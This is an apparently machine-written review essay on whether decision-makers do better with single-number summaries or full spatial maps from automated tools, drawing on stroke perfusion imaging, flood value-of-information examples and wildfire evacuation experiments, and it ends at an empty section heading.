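# Single numbers and full maps: how people use the output of automated tools in safety-critical decisions

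## What do these tools show, and what does the person have to decide?

Many automated tools in medicine, engineering and hazard forecasting produce spatial output, a result that varies from place to place. A flood model gives a water depth for every square of a grid, and a radiotherapy planning system gives a dose for every small block of tissue. The same tools usually also report a numerical summary, a single figure such as the greatest depth or the share of a tumour that receives the planned dose. Somebody then has to decide what to do, such as whether to clear a street or approve a treatment plan, and can use the summary, the spatial output or both. Researchers have written at length about people who trust automation too much or too little, but much less about whether the form of the output makes a difference.

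In stroke medicine, a map and single numbers appear on the same screen. *RAPID perfusion CT in acute ischemic stroke* (Buoso, Bernetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a 70-year-old who arrived with nausea, headache and weakness down one side of the body. A large artery to the brain had closed. A CT scanner followed a dye through the brain, and a commercial program called RAPID turned the scans into a coloured map. According to *Qualitative versus automatic evaluation of CT perfusion parameters*, RAPID uses pink for the ischaemic core, which is tissue the software classes as beyond rescue, and green for tissue that blood reaches late. The program also reported 57 mL of core, 224 mL of underperfused tissue, and a ratio of 3.9 between the two volumes.

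A doctor looking at this screen has to decide whether to perform a thrombectomy, an operation to pull the clot out with a catheter. Reopening the artery can save tissue that is starved of blood but still alive. It can't save the core, and a large core raises the risk of bleeding.

### From the scan to the decision

The 57 mL sits at the end of a long calculation, which Morelli, Spallazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CT Perfusion in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, take apart. The scanner images the brain again and again as the dye passes, for 50 to 60 seconds in the protocol of *Risk Stratification for Early Neurological Deterioration After Mechanical Thrombectomy*. Each point in the brain yields a curve of dye concentration over time, C(t). Another curve, the arterial input function AIF(t), records the dye as it arrives in a large artery. The doctor cares about neither curve as such.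 The interesting quantity is how the small vessels at that point handle blood, and the model expresses it as a residue function R(t): the fraction of dye still in the tissue t seconds after an imaginary instantaneous injection. With blood flow (CBF) written out, the relation is

C(t) = CBF × [AIF(t) ⊗ R(t)]

where ⊗ stands for convolution, the running sum of the tissue's responses to each successive bit of arriving dye. The scan supplies C and AIF. The software has to work backwards to CBF and R, and since small errors in the curves can grow into large errors in the answer, it also has to suppress noise. Programs differ in how they do this, so they can draw different maps from one scan.

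The solution gives the blood flow at each point and Tmax, the time at which the recovered response peaks. The map shows these values as colours. RAPID then counts a point as core if its blood flow is below 30% of the level in the opposite hemisphere, and as underperfused if its Tmax exceeds 6 seconds. Adding up the points of each kind gives the two volumes. Subtracting the core volume from the underperfused volume gives the mismatch, here 167 mL of tissue that treatment might save, and dividing the underperfused volume by the core volume gives the ratio of 3.9.

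*2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) summarises the imaging rule of DEFUSE 3, a trial of late thrombectomy. The rule applies further cutoffs to the totals: a core under 70 mL, a mismatch above 15 mL and a ratio above 1.8. The 70-year-old meets all three criteria.

These cutoffs are easy to confuse. Everyone who applies the rule can see the 70 mL limit, but the 6-second limit is set inside the software and affects the volume before anyone compares it with anything. In another of Buoso and colleagues' patients, the underperfused volume was 125 mL at the usual 6 seconds, 182 mL at 4 seconds and 56 mL at 10 seconds, although her brain was the same in all three cases. Morelli and colleagues therefore treat the maps as estimates, not as measurements of dead tissue. They also point out that the maps in clinical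 use still come mostly from fixed mathematical models rather than networks that learned from data, so the problem of relying on a tool's number is not limited to AI.

A person can intervene at nearly every step of this process, although full automation has removed some of the opportunities. In *Qualitative versus automatic evaluation*, an operator using the General Electric program marked the artery and the vein by hand, which RAPID does not require. In *Quantitative multi-slice spiral CT perfusion parameters as predictors of collateral status*, two neuroradiologists independently reviewed the vessel curves, the motion correction, the maps and the lesion outlines. The protocol let them correct a result by hand only where it was anatomically or physiologically implausible. This was a research setting, and a doctor on call at night is unlikely to have two specialists available for such a review.

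Buoso and colleagues recommend six steps for ordinary practice. The person reading the scans looks for early damage on the plain CT, finds the blocked artery on an angiogram, notes the core volume, notes the underperfused volume, weighs the mismatch between the two together with the state of the bypass vessels, and finally checks the image quality. Their workflow diagram puts the quality check before the volumes. That order seems better, because one of their patients moved in the scanner and had a measured core of 0 mL even though the plain CT already showed damage.

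It also matters when the output appears. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a statement by five radiology societies, distinguishes several arrangements. A tool used as a second reader shows its result after the radiologist has formed a view. A concurrent reader shows its marks on the image from the start, and a first reader produces findings that the radiologist then checks. In triage, the tool only sorts the queue. The person can still reject the output at the end. For high-risk AI systems in the EU, the European Commission's *Article 14* legally requires that the human overseer be able to disregard, override or reverse it.

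### Three kinds of coloured picture

The perfusion map is a predicted field, meaning a spatial output that gives the value of a physical quantity at each location. Predicted maps of flood depth, radiation dose and stress in a steel beam are other examples. A predicted field can be wrong at a particular location, and someone can in principle check it there, with a measuring staff for a flood or a later MRI for a stroke.

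An ensemble is a set of model runs that show the range of possible outcomes. Forecasters run the model perhaps fifty times, slightly varying the starting conditions or the model's settings, and each run produces its own map. Nobody can study fifty maps in a hurry, so users often get a summary, such as the average of the runs or the share of runs in which each street floods. These summaries look like the map from a single run but have to be read differently. A street coloured for 40% floods in 40% of the runs, and the colour doesn't show how deep the water would be. An average map may not resemble any of the runs behind it.

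An explanation heatmap is a different kind of output, an overlay that marks the regions of an image with the most influence on a model's score. Brady and colleagues mention heat maps among the early efforts to deal with the "black box" problem in radiology, where a network takes an X-ray and returns a score without showing how it got there. Red over the lower left lung means that those pixels influenced the score. It does not mean that disease is there, or that deeper red marks more severe disease. A later scan could show whether the lung is diseased, but it could not show whether the heatmap was right, because the heatmap makes no prediction about the lung.

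The colours invite confusion, because all three commonly run from cool to hot. (A box that detection software draws round a suspected nodule fits none of them neatly. It makes a claim about a place, which a biopsy can test, but gives no quantity.)

### Three kinds of number

A figure of 30% on a screen might be the share of a lung that receives more than a given dose, the chance of rain at one airfield, or a classifier's score for pneumonia.

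The lung figure is a statistic computed from the field, like a maximum, a volume or the 57 mL of core, so anyone who has the field and the threshold can recompute it. The airfield figure is a prediction for one place, and it may be excellent there but useless a few kilometres away. A point prediction is a forecast of this sort that gives a single best estimate without its range of error, such as "1.2 metres of water at the hospital entrance". The term also covers a lone estimate of a quantity that has no particular location.

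A risk score can be calculated without a map. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, gives the example of software that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. Gadala (2017), in *Automation Bias*, studied doctors' decisions with a similar tool, a glaucoma risk calculator.

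Perfusion software for stroke computes a map and then calculates the volume from it. A doctor who spots an absurd patch on the map has therefore also found an error in the volume, which includes that patch. When a risk score comes with a picture, the two are often produced in the opposite order. An X-ray classifier computes the score, and a separate procedure then generates a heatmap to explain it. An odd-looking heatmap is harder to interpret because the score may be wrong, or the score may be right and the heatmap a poor explanation of it.

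Any kind of number can also seem more certain than the data behind it justify. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns of this for probabilities given to two decimal places.

### Why tools report a single number

Speed is the usual reason for using automated analysis, but this argument is weaker than it looks because a trained doctor can also read a map quickly. Prabhakaran and colleagues list early recognition of core size and earlier activation of the treatment team among the advantages of automated analysis, provided that the extra scan takes little time. *Visual versus automated CT perfusion for outcome prediction in anterior circulation stroke* reports that doctors still widely judge perfusion maps by eye, partly because it is fast. The number probably saves the most time for people who are not at the screen, such as a surgeon at home who receives two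 volumes in a message.

A better reason to use a volume is that it lets a hospital compare the predicted core with the damage that a scan shows days later, or this year's patients with last year's, which nobody could do reliably from remembered pictures. These comparisons work best within one software package, because different packages can give volumes 15 to 20 mL apart for the same scan. A registry can also store a volume, such as 57 mL, so that a reviewer can later check whether the doctor followed the rule. The guideline lists quality improvement among the uses of automated analysis.

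Written rules also make single numbers almost unavoidable. A trial that recruits at many hospitals needs an entry criterion that every hospital applies in the same way, and "the map looks salvageable" is too subjective for that. EXTEND, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs given late, required a mismatch ratio above 1.2, a mismatch volume above 10 mL and a core under 70 mL. When a trial like this succeeds, clinicians adopt its thresholds.

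Summaries have another advantage under American device regulation. Under the FDA's guidance, software that analyses a medical image is a regulated device, but a summary of its findings, such as "twelve CAD annotations are present" (marks from computer-aided detection), counts as ordinary medical information. Other software may process that summary without becoming a device, provided the software meets the remaining criteria. One of these is that the clinician can independently review the basis of a recommendation, which gets harder as more steps separate the summary from the image.

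### Relying too much and too little

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Buoso and colleagues show an MRI-confirmed stroke in the cerebellum for which RAPID reported 0 mL of core and 0 mL of underperfused tissue. A doctor who sent such a patient home because of the zeros would be over-relying on the tool, while one who dismissed a correct result favouring clot removal and left the clot in place would be under-relying on it.

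For decisions from summaries the definition of over-reliance needs to be wider, because a number can be right and still be a bad guide. Over-reliance here therefore includes following an output when other available information should have changed the decision. Buoso and colleagues describe an 85-year-old with 21 mL of core and 82 mL of underperfused tissue. Her ratio was 3.9, the same as the 70-year-old's. But in her case 60% of the underperfused tissue had a delay of more than 10 seconds, against 20% in his or hers, and the authors take this as a sign of failing bypass vessels and a fast-growing stroke. Neither ratio was a mistake. (The fact that separates the two patients is, admittedly, another number and not something one could see only on the map.)

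Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion instead of checking for oneself, as when a radiologist adopts the category a program proposes for a mammogram without working through the image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, traces the idea to research on aviation. Automation bias is a disposition, whereas over-reliance is something a person does in a given case. A biased doctor with a good tool may go years without a visible error. Usage varies, though, and Gadala lists over-reliance as one of several possible explanations of automation bias, along with complacency and effects of attention. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* separates errors of commission, where the person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, where the person fails to act because the tool raised no alarm, as would happen with the cerebellar zeros.

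*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance more strictly, as occurring only when wrong advice changes a person's correct first answer. By that definition, a doctor who saw the volume before forming a view could not be counted as over-relying.

### What direct evidence would look like

A direct test of the number against the map would use one set of cases and one model. It would randomly assign doctors or engineers to see only the number, only the map, or both, and compare their decisions with the known correct answers. The model has to be the same for every group, because otherwise a difference between models could be mistaken for an effect of presentation. The set also needs cases in which the tool is wrong, and cases in which the number looks reassuring but the map does not. Without these cases, someone who follows the number blindly would score the same as someone who reads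 all the output carefully.

Two measures help in interpreting the results. The value of information is how much extra information would improve the expected outcome for an ideal decision-maker. If the map wouldn't help that ideal decision-maker, a real person isn't at fault for not using it. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of positive cases judged correctly and the share of negative cases judged correctly. If nine in ten patients need no treatment, a doctor who never recommends treatment is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%.

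Much of the literature falls short of this design. Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and found 22 studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance. Twenty of them used novices, and the most common settings were education, business and leisure. Experiments on wrong advice usually vary whether the advice is right, not how it is presented. *Visual versus automated CT perfusion* is closer in subject because it compares reading by eye with automated volumes, but it tests which better predicts the patient's outcome, not what a doctor would decide from each. Some studies add an explanation heatmap to a score, but such a heatmap is a different kind of picture from a flood map or a dose distribution.

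In stroke, once the surgeon has removed the clot, nobody can find out how much of the tissue marked green would have died without the operation, so the "right answer" for a case may rest on a panel's judgement.

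## What is lost when a spatial result is reduced to one number?

The mismatch ratio of 3.9 that two of the stroke patients shared also fits someone with 5 mL of core and 19.5 mL of underperfused tissue, and someone with 100 mL and 390 mL. The 70-year-old met the DEFUSE 3 imaging rule, but neither of these two would, because the first has a mismatch of only 14.5 mL and the second has too large a core. So the ratio alone isn't enough to apply the rule. The two volumes are enough, since anyone who has them can work out all three criteria. (Whether the rule makes good use of the map is another matter.)

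A summary is sufficient for a decision only if at least one action is best for all the fields that share it. Sevetlidis (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning*, proves this for any reduced description of an input. For example, if actions a and b are equally good for one field and only a is good for another, the two fields can share a summary because a suits both.

Whether a summary discards too much depends on how serious the possible mistakes are, so no one can judge this until someone specifies the decision. Sevetlidis gives the example of two cases with probabilities of 55% and 95%. Both can be given the same label without losing anything if the user only has to name the likelier class, but not if the user has to report the probability.

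### One hospital, ten districts

Suppose a town has ten districts of equal size, one of which contains a hospital. Exactly one district will flood, and all ten are equally likely to. Evacuating the hospital means a loss of 2, in arbitrary units, whether or not its district floods. Staying means no loss if the hospital remains dry and a loss of 10 if it floods. The flood model's numerical summary is "10% of the area floods".

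Ten different maps fit that number. Leaving is better on the one map where the hospital is under water (a loss of 2, against 10 for staying), while staying is better on the other nine (a loss of 0, against 2 for leaving). The number is not sufficient to determine the best action, because that depends on which map is correct.

The value of information measures how much this matters. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, write R(V) for the expected payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the information V, knows how it relates to the truth, and always takes the best action given what it shows. The value of a map to someone who already has the number is then

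value of the map = R(number and map) − R(number)

When the outcomes are losses, the subtraction runs the other way: the expected loss with the number alone, minus the expected loss with both.

If the manager has only the single number, the hospital's chance of flooding is one in ten. Staying has an expected loss of 0.1 × 10 = 1 and evacuating has a loss of 2, so the manager should stay.

If the manager also has a perfect map, they evacuate in the one case in ten where the map marks the hospital's district and stay in the other nine. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.2, so the map lowers the expected loss by 0.8.

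A real map might mark the right district only 70% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine. The probability that it correctly marks the hospital's district is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. For it to mark that district wrongly, another district must flood, the map must be wrong, and the error must fall on the hospital's district, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 × 1/9 = 0.03. The map therefore marks the hospital's district in 10% of cases, and the district floods in 0.07 / 0.10 = 70% of those. Staying when the district is marked has an expected loss of 7, so the manager should go.

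In the other 90% of cases, the map marks a different district. The hospital still floods in 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 of all cases, so it floods in 0.03 / 0.9, or one in thirty, of the cases where the map marks a different district. Staying then has an expected loss of about 0.33, against 2 for evacuating, so the manager should stay. The table shows how much each situation contributes to the overall expected loss.

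| | Map marks the hospital's district | Map marks another district | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Always evacuate | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Best action in each situation | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The 70% map cuts the expected loss from 1 to 0.5, so it is worth 0.5.

### When the map stops being worth anything

If the manager evacuates whenever the map marks the hospital, the same steps give an expected loss of 0.2 + (1 − q), or 1.2 − q, for a map with accuracy q. Ignoring the map gives an expected loss of 1. The two are equal at q = 0.2, so a map that is right 20% of the time or less is worthless here.

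The 20% is the ratio of the two costs. *Statistical post-processing of heat index ensemble forecasts* (2020) gives the rule forecasters use for such decisions, which is to protect if the probability of the event exceeds the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. Here that ratio is 2/10. When a 20% map marks the hospital, the risk rises from 10% to 20%, where evacuating and staying have the same expected cost. Staying is then among the best actions whatever the map shows, so the number becomes sufficient by Sevetlidis's rule for ties.

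A map that is right 20% of the time is still right twice as often as a blind guess, and someone else could use it. If evacuating meant a loss of 1.5 for the hospital, the same map would reduce its expected loss from 1 to 0.95. A general accuracy score, however carefully measured, isn't enough to determine whether a particular user needs the map.

### Decisions that need only the number

Suppose the fire service has to decide how many pumps to send to the town. A flooded district needs three pumps, and the central depot can serve every district equally well. If 10% of the area floods, the town needs three pumps for one flooded district, whichever of the ten maps is correct, so even a perfect map would not change the decision. A map would help if crews had to park the pumps in the right district beforehand, or if the number of pumps depended on the depth of the water, which the percentage leaves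 out.

One case in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) is a real decision about whether to build a flood detention basin on the Danube in Bavaria. A model estimates the expected yearly flood risk in the study area, and the rule is to build the basin if the expected benefits exceed the costs. Two damage maps with the same total lead to the same decision, even if one of them puts most of the damage in a single village. Anyone who objects to that is objecting to how the rule counts losses, and if it counted them differently, the total would no longer be enough to make the decision.

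Information is also worthless to someone who has no choice to make. *Scenario-based Optimization Models for Power Grid Resilience to Extreme Flooding Events* (2023) calculates how much a power company would gain from perfect flood forecasts when it decides in advance how to protect its grid. If the budget is zero, the gain is zero, because the company can't act on the forecasts.

### Choosing a better number

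The hospital manager's problem is mainly that the single number is the wrong one. The water depth at the hospital is also a single number, but if it comes from a perfect map, it leads to the same decision as the whole map, with the same expected loss of 0.2. A label of "wet" or "dry" would also be enough. Whitmeyer (2026) proves this more generally in *Bins*. If the decision is fixed and a summary can use only a limited number of messages, the best summary gives each message its own action and sorts the cases by the action they require.

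That works only for people who know the decision in advance. The depth at the hospital is of little use to a school two districts away. *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (De Heide, 2026) shows that a summary is safe for every possible later decision only if it keeps everything in the data that bears on the unknown truth. The 70% map cannot be safely compressed at all, because each of the ten possible marks points to a different district and merging any two would hurt somebody. At 10% accuracy the marks are pure noise, so everyone can ignore the map. De Heide notes that coarser summaries may be acceptable when the range of decisions is limited or a small loss is tolerable. Most practical summaries, including the dose-volume histograms of radiotherapy, depend on one of these conditions.

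Maps can also be summaries, as when American flood maps sort a continuously varying hazard into a few zones. *The FLOod Probability Interpolation Tool (FLOPIT)* (2020) criticises these maps for leaving out key information. Two houses in the same zone can face quite different chances of flooding. Knowing the zone is enough to tell whether a zone-wide rule applies to both houses, but not whether raising one of them is worth the money. The tool estimates the probabilities between the zone boundaries and produces a continuous map.

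A summary can also discard the range of possible outcomes, even when only one place matters. *Forecasting* (2020) gives a flood example in which a planner who calculates damage from the expected value gets zero, while one who averages damage over the whole forecast distribution gets 6.59 million dollars. This can happen when damage starts only above a certain water level and the expected value lies below it. Similarly, the hospital's most likely outcome is "dry", which suggests a loss of 0, although the expected loss from staying is 1. In the power-grid work, planning on a point prediction or an average flood gave clearly worse decisions than using a set of scenarios. Even a small set of imperfect scenarios came close to what a perfect forecast would have achieved. An optimisation program made those decisions, so the results show how much the extra information could help an ideal user, but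 not what a human planner would do with it.

### A good number against a poor map

So far the manager has had the map in addition to the number. If the manager has to choose between them, the number can be the better choice. Suppose a second model predicts only whether water will reach the hospital, and is right 95% of the time both when it will and when it won't. It gives a warning in 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 14% of cases, and evacuating each time adds 0.14 × 2 = 0.28 to the expected loss. It misses a flood in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of cases, which adds 0.005 × 10 = 0.05. The total is 0.33, well below the 0.5 for the 70% map.

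A forecast for one place may be more accurate than a full map because measurements can be concentrated there. De Heide also considers measurements at several independent places when nobody knows in advance which one will matter. The average number of measurements needed to keep the error rate at each place below a given limit is exactly proportional to the number of places, so ten places need ten times as many as one. Real floods require fewer extra measurements, because a reading in one street also gives information about the next, and de Heide warns against treating the result as a general rule for unknown targets. But someone with a fixed budget for gauges and a single hospital to protect may still do best to put most of the gauges near the hospital.

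The source that is better for the hospital isn't better for everyone. For a school in another district with the same costs, the hospital forecast never changes the best action and leaves the expected loss at 1, while the map still cuts it to 0.5. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines one source as more informative than another only if it can match the other's results in every decision problem. By that definition, neither the map nor the hospital forecast is more informative. However, the number and the map together are always at least as informative as the number alone.

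The value of a map also depends on what other information the user has. Guo and colleagues point out that two pieces of information can each be useless alone but decisive when combined. For example, a depth map without a colour scale shows where the water is deepest, but not whether it is five centimetres or two metres deep. The maximum depth gives that number but not the location, so a manager might need both to decide what to do.

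### Why extra information can hurt a real user

For an ideal user, free information never makes the expected result worse. I. J. Good published the best-known proof in 1967, although *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) identifies an early version of the argument in a 1931 paper. The table above shows why the claim holds. Without the map, a user has to choose one row and accept its total. With the map, the user can choose the smaller entry in each column, and the sum of those entries can't exceed either row's total. *The Value of Knowledge*, by Skyrms, gives a short proof in which the gain is zero if every result would lead to the same action.

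Skyrms also lists the proof's assumptions. The information must be free, and getting it must not change the situation. His counterexample to the second assumption is a film comedy in which Costello, asked whether a match is still dry, lights it to make sure. The user must also draw the right conclusion from the information and then take the best action.

A hospital manager may fail to meet several of these conditions. Reading the map takes time that the evacuation may need. The manager may also overestimate the map's accuracy. If the map is right only 10% of the time, it is no better than chance, and a manager who evacuates whenever it marks the hospital has an expected loss of 1.1, compared with 1 without the map. Misreading has a similar effect. A perfect map that the manager reads correctly 60% of the time, with the errors spread evenly, is no more useful than a map that is right 60% of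 the time and read without error.

Most evidence on how people use extra information comes from tasks without maps. Guo and colleagues applied their formula to an experiment in which people judged whether videos were fake, first alone and then with an AI model's prediction. A flickering face was the most valuable clue that participants failed to exploit on their own. Seeing the prediction helped them somewhat, but they still got much less out of that clue than the model did.

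Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed from a case and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal user who already has both. The same argument applies to a volume computed from a perfusion map. An ideal doctor with the map would have no use for the 57 mL, but a real doctor can't add up thousands of coloured points by eye and may well need it. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed experiments with real users. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and highlighting the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7, though random highlights contain no information about the review. In another, people judged whether beer reviews were positive, and explanations for both possible answers lowered their accuracy by about 2 points.

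## Do people decide differently from a number than from a map?

People often decide differently when a map replaces a number, even when both contain the information they need. For example, they might see their house on a coloured map instead of reading that there is "a 40–50% chance" of fire. In most of the experiments on this, people imagine living in a house threatened by wildfire and choose whether to leave.

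These experiments test less than a comparison between 57 mL and a perfusion map would. The number is the chance of fire at the participant's own house, so it is more like the water depth at the hospital than the share of the town that floods. The maps show probabilities, not a physical quantity such as heat. The experiments can therefore show whether the form of the output changes decisions, but not how people cope when a summary leaves out something they need.

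### Wildfire decisions with and without time pressure

Cheong, Kinkeldey and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the impact of visualization of risk upon emergency route-planning*, look back on three wildfire experiments that Cheong's team published in 2016. The team compared a text version of the risk with five styles of map, and paid the 180 participants according to how well they decided. According to *Red Alert*, a University of Melbourne article evidently about the same experiments, people had only five seconds to decide in the second experiment and had to do another task at the same time in the third.

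Two papers describe the results without time pressure differently. *Numerical and Visual Representations of Uncertainty Lead to Different Patterns*, by Matzen, Howell and colleagues, reports that people who saw the numerical version evacuated more often and were right more often. Cheong and her co-authors, who collected the data, are more cautious. They report that with enough time and no distraction, people decided about equally well whatever form the information took. Their reading is safer. The numerical version made people more likely to leave, but it is doubtful that it improved their decisions.

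Under time pressure, results did differ between formats. Text was among the worst, as was a map that showed only simplified boundaries. A map coloured with a spectrum of hues did best, ahead of maps using the shaded single-colour scales that cartographic principles favour. How a map compared with text therefore depended on the map's design.

Cheong and colleagues also insist on judging the decision rather than the outcome, since someone who stays at a 10% risk and loses the house may still have decided well. Much of the research doesn't study decisions at all. Cheong and colleagues cite a survey of 86 articles on displays of uncertainty, in which work on how accurately people read a display outnumbered work on the quality of their decisions by about ten to one. *Understanding the challenges in bushfire map use and effective decision-making* likewise claims that maps can help people understand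 a fire better than text messages do, but better understanding may not change what people do about the fire.

### What a good decision is worth

Matzen and her colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, turned the wildfire choice into a game with fixed payoffs. Participants earn 5 cents for a correct decision, meaning that they leave a house that burns or stay in one that doesn't. Leaving always costs 2 cents. Staying in a house that burns costs 10 cents. If p is the chance of fire, the expected payoffs in cents are

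leaving: 5p − 2

staying: 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p

Leaving and staying are worth the same at p = 0.35. At 45%, leaving is worth 2 cents more, and at 65% it is worth 6 cents more. The participants knew the payoffs but not this threshold, and they saw after each trial whether the house had burned. The payoffs can be used to judge whether a format that leads more people to leave also improves their decisions.

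### A probability drawn as icons

The group first ran the game without maps. In the 2023 study, 98 people in two experiments saw the risk either as a natural frequency, such as "a 60 in 100 chance", or as an icon array. An icon array is a grid of small squares or houses in which the orange ones show the chance of fire. It is not a map, because an icon's position has no geographical meaning, but the comparison still isolates the effect of drawing a probability, since both versions give exactly the same figure.

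People evacuated more often when they saw icons. This difference appeared at moderate risks, and the format hardly mattered when the risk was very high or very low. Scattering the orange icons at random through a grid of 100 raised evacuation rates further. People answered in about two seconds, which is too fast to count icons, so they were presumably estimating the number and overestimating it.

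The second experiment moved the risk slightly above or below the round figures. With an orderly grid, people left 25% of the time when the risk was 38 or 39%, and 42% of the time when it was 41 or 42%, where the few extra icons started a new row. With scattered icons, people left 60% of the time at 41 or 42%. Leaving was the better choice at all of these risks, so the greater caution was an improvement, but the payoffs don't justify a jump at 40%.

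Only four of the 98 participants made the same decisions in every format, and one of those four used the most profitable threshold. The other 94 had thresholds that shifted with the format.

### Text against wildfire maps

*Transparent Risks* (Matzen, Howell and colleagues, 2024) then added maps, in three experiments with 96, 72 and 80 people. Each participant made 135 decisions. In some, a sentence gave the chance of fire as a range. In the others, an X marked the house on a map with coloured risk bands, and a legend gave the range for each band. The experiments also varied how narrow the ranges were, which the paper calls specificity. The ranges were 30, 15 or 10 percentage points wide.

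This time the map made people less cautious. In all three experiments, they left more often when they read text than when they saw a map.

When the range is wide, people seem to decide differently from a map than from a sentence because the map also shows where in the band a house lies. A house in the 40–70% band may be near the inner edge, towards the fire, or near the outer edge. People who saw the map were less likely to leave when the house was near the outer edge. People who read "40–70%" could not tell where in the band the house was and seemed to decide from the upper figure.

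Matzen and colleagues fairly describe the map users' choices as more nuanced, but the nuance doesn't improve their payoffs. Even at the outer edge of that band the risk is 40–50%, so leaving is still the better choice. Because the ranges meet at 40%, close to the threshold, the sentence gives people practically all they need to decide. The position of the house adds almost nothing useful, and here it led people to stay when they should have left.

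The gap grew as the ranges narrowed. The researchers had expected it to shrink, since a house can't be far from either edge of a narrow band. Most of the growth came from one style of map, which showed risk in a single colour, solid where the risk is high and more transparent towards the edge. With the narrowest bands in the first experiment, people left significantly less often with these maps than with text at every risk from 20–30% up to 60–70%, and above 40% this cost them money.

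Other maps produced results much closer to those for text. *Transparent Risks*, Matzen and Tuft's supplement to the 2024 paper, gives the statistical tests band by band. After correction for the number of comparisons, results for an ordinary map with a different hue for each band did not differ significantly from those for text in any band, at any width. This rules out a simple claim that maps make people complacent, though it doesn't prove that the two formats are equivalent.

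The second experiment tested whether colour caused the effect, since the transparent maps had been blue, an odd colour for fire. Orange maps had the same effect. The third added dark lines around the transparent bands, in case people couldn't tell which band the house was in. Evacuation rose slightly, but not significantly. Boundary lines can themselves change how people read a risk, which is a familiar concern with hurricane track displays.

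The study has some limitations. Only 12 of the 248 participants had ever evacuated from a real disaster. Participants used their own screens, and a faint overlay may be nearly invisible on a bright one. The risk also fell steadily with distance from the fire, so some people may have judged by distance and ignored the bands.

### Darker looks more dangerous

*Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) reports three follow-up experiments on the same task, with 96, 60 and 60 people. They tested the suspicion that people take darker colours to mean more of something, even when the legend gives a number for each colour. The first experiment reversed the colour scale for half the maps, so that the highest risk was palest. The second alternated light and dark bands, so darkness had no consistent relation to risk. The third put the alternating bands on a dark background.

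In all three, people left more often when the house was in a dark band. The same person sometimes left a house in a dark band but stayed in one in a paler band with a higher stated risk, even though the legend was on the screen and nobody was rushed.

The experiments also repeated the comparison with text:

| Experiment | Left after reading text | Left after seeing a map |
|---|---|---|
| Normal and reversed colour scales | 66% | 57–63% |
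| Alternating light and dark bands | 67% | 61–62% |
| Alternating bands, dark background | 65% | 62–64% |

The gap is a few percentage points, and it was no longer significant on the dark background. In the 2024 experiments, all nine risk levels came up equally often, which made leaving on about 67% of trials the most profitable strategy. The text readers left at close to that rate. This is weak evidence that they chose well, because mistakes in both directions can cancel out in an overall rate, but it suggests that text did not simply make people over-cautious.

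This replication is useful but limited. The text effect recurred twice and weakened once, but all three tests used the same laboratory's game and participants from the same online platform, Amazon Mechanical Turk.

### Why one picture raises caution and another lowers it

The two Sandia projects seem to contradict each other, because icons made people more cautious than numbers did, but maps made them less cautious than text. Matzen and colleagues set out to explain earlier conflicts of this kind. In an older stock-buying experiment by Bisantz and colleagues, people who saw probabilities as pictures spread their money over more small purchases than people who saw numbers. The difference shrank as the probability ranges narrowed.

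They proposed two explanations. One was specificity, since some studies had given people a single figure and others a range. The other was context, since a map, unlike an icon array, shows where the house is in relation to the fire. Context fits the results with wide bands. Narrower ranges widened the gap between text and maps, which is not what they had predicted from specificity.

Lightness explains much of the remaining difference. A fading overlay makes a 45% risk look pale, and people treat pale as safe. Scattered orange icons seem to make a risk look larger than it is. If that is right, whether a picture makes people more cautious than a number depends on how large the picture makes the risk look.

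In Cheong's 2016 experiments, transparent maps produced slightly more evacuation than hue maps, the reverse of what the Sandia group found. This may be because Cheong's grey overlays looked darker on the screen, but that is a guess. The 2024 paper leaves the cause of the transparency effect open. The 2025 experiments support lightness as the cause, but they did not directly compare the two groups' maps.

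### When the second picture contains more

The wildfire studies changed the form of the information while keeping its content nearly constant. *Visualizing volcanic ash forecasts* (Mulder, Lickiss and colleagues, 2017) mostly changed the content instead. Advisory centres issue charts of the outermost extent of a volcanic ash cloud. During the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, airlines wanted more detail, and the UK Met Office added forecasts of ash concentration. The researchers surveyed 25 delegates from research and airline operations about flight paths, using both kinds of chart.

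With the concentration forecasts, the delegates were more willing to accept the safer paths and less willing to accept the riskier ones. Extra detail should have this effect, because an outline of the cloud doesn't distinguish thin ash at the edge from dense ash in the middle. Mulder and colleagues conclude that concentration forecasts seem to reduce cancellations while maintaining safety.

Both charts are spatial, so the survey is evidence about specificity and doesn't compare a number with a map. It also differs from the wildfire games, where the map's extra detail could hardly change the best decision. For a flight path, the concentration along the route may determine the best decision.

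When the delegates drew their own no-fly zones, most made them larger than the area of unsafe ash in the forecast, apparently to allow for error that the chart did not show. Compared with a single forecast, conflicting forecasts made the delegates more conservative overall, and also less able to distinguish routes by risk. They became more willing to fly the high-risk routes and less willing to fly the low-risk ones. Delegates from operations took more risk than those from research, but with 25 people in total, this is weak evidence for any general claim about either group.

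### What the time limit changes

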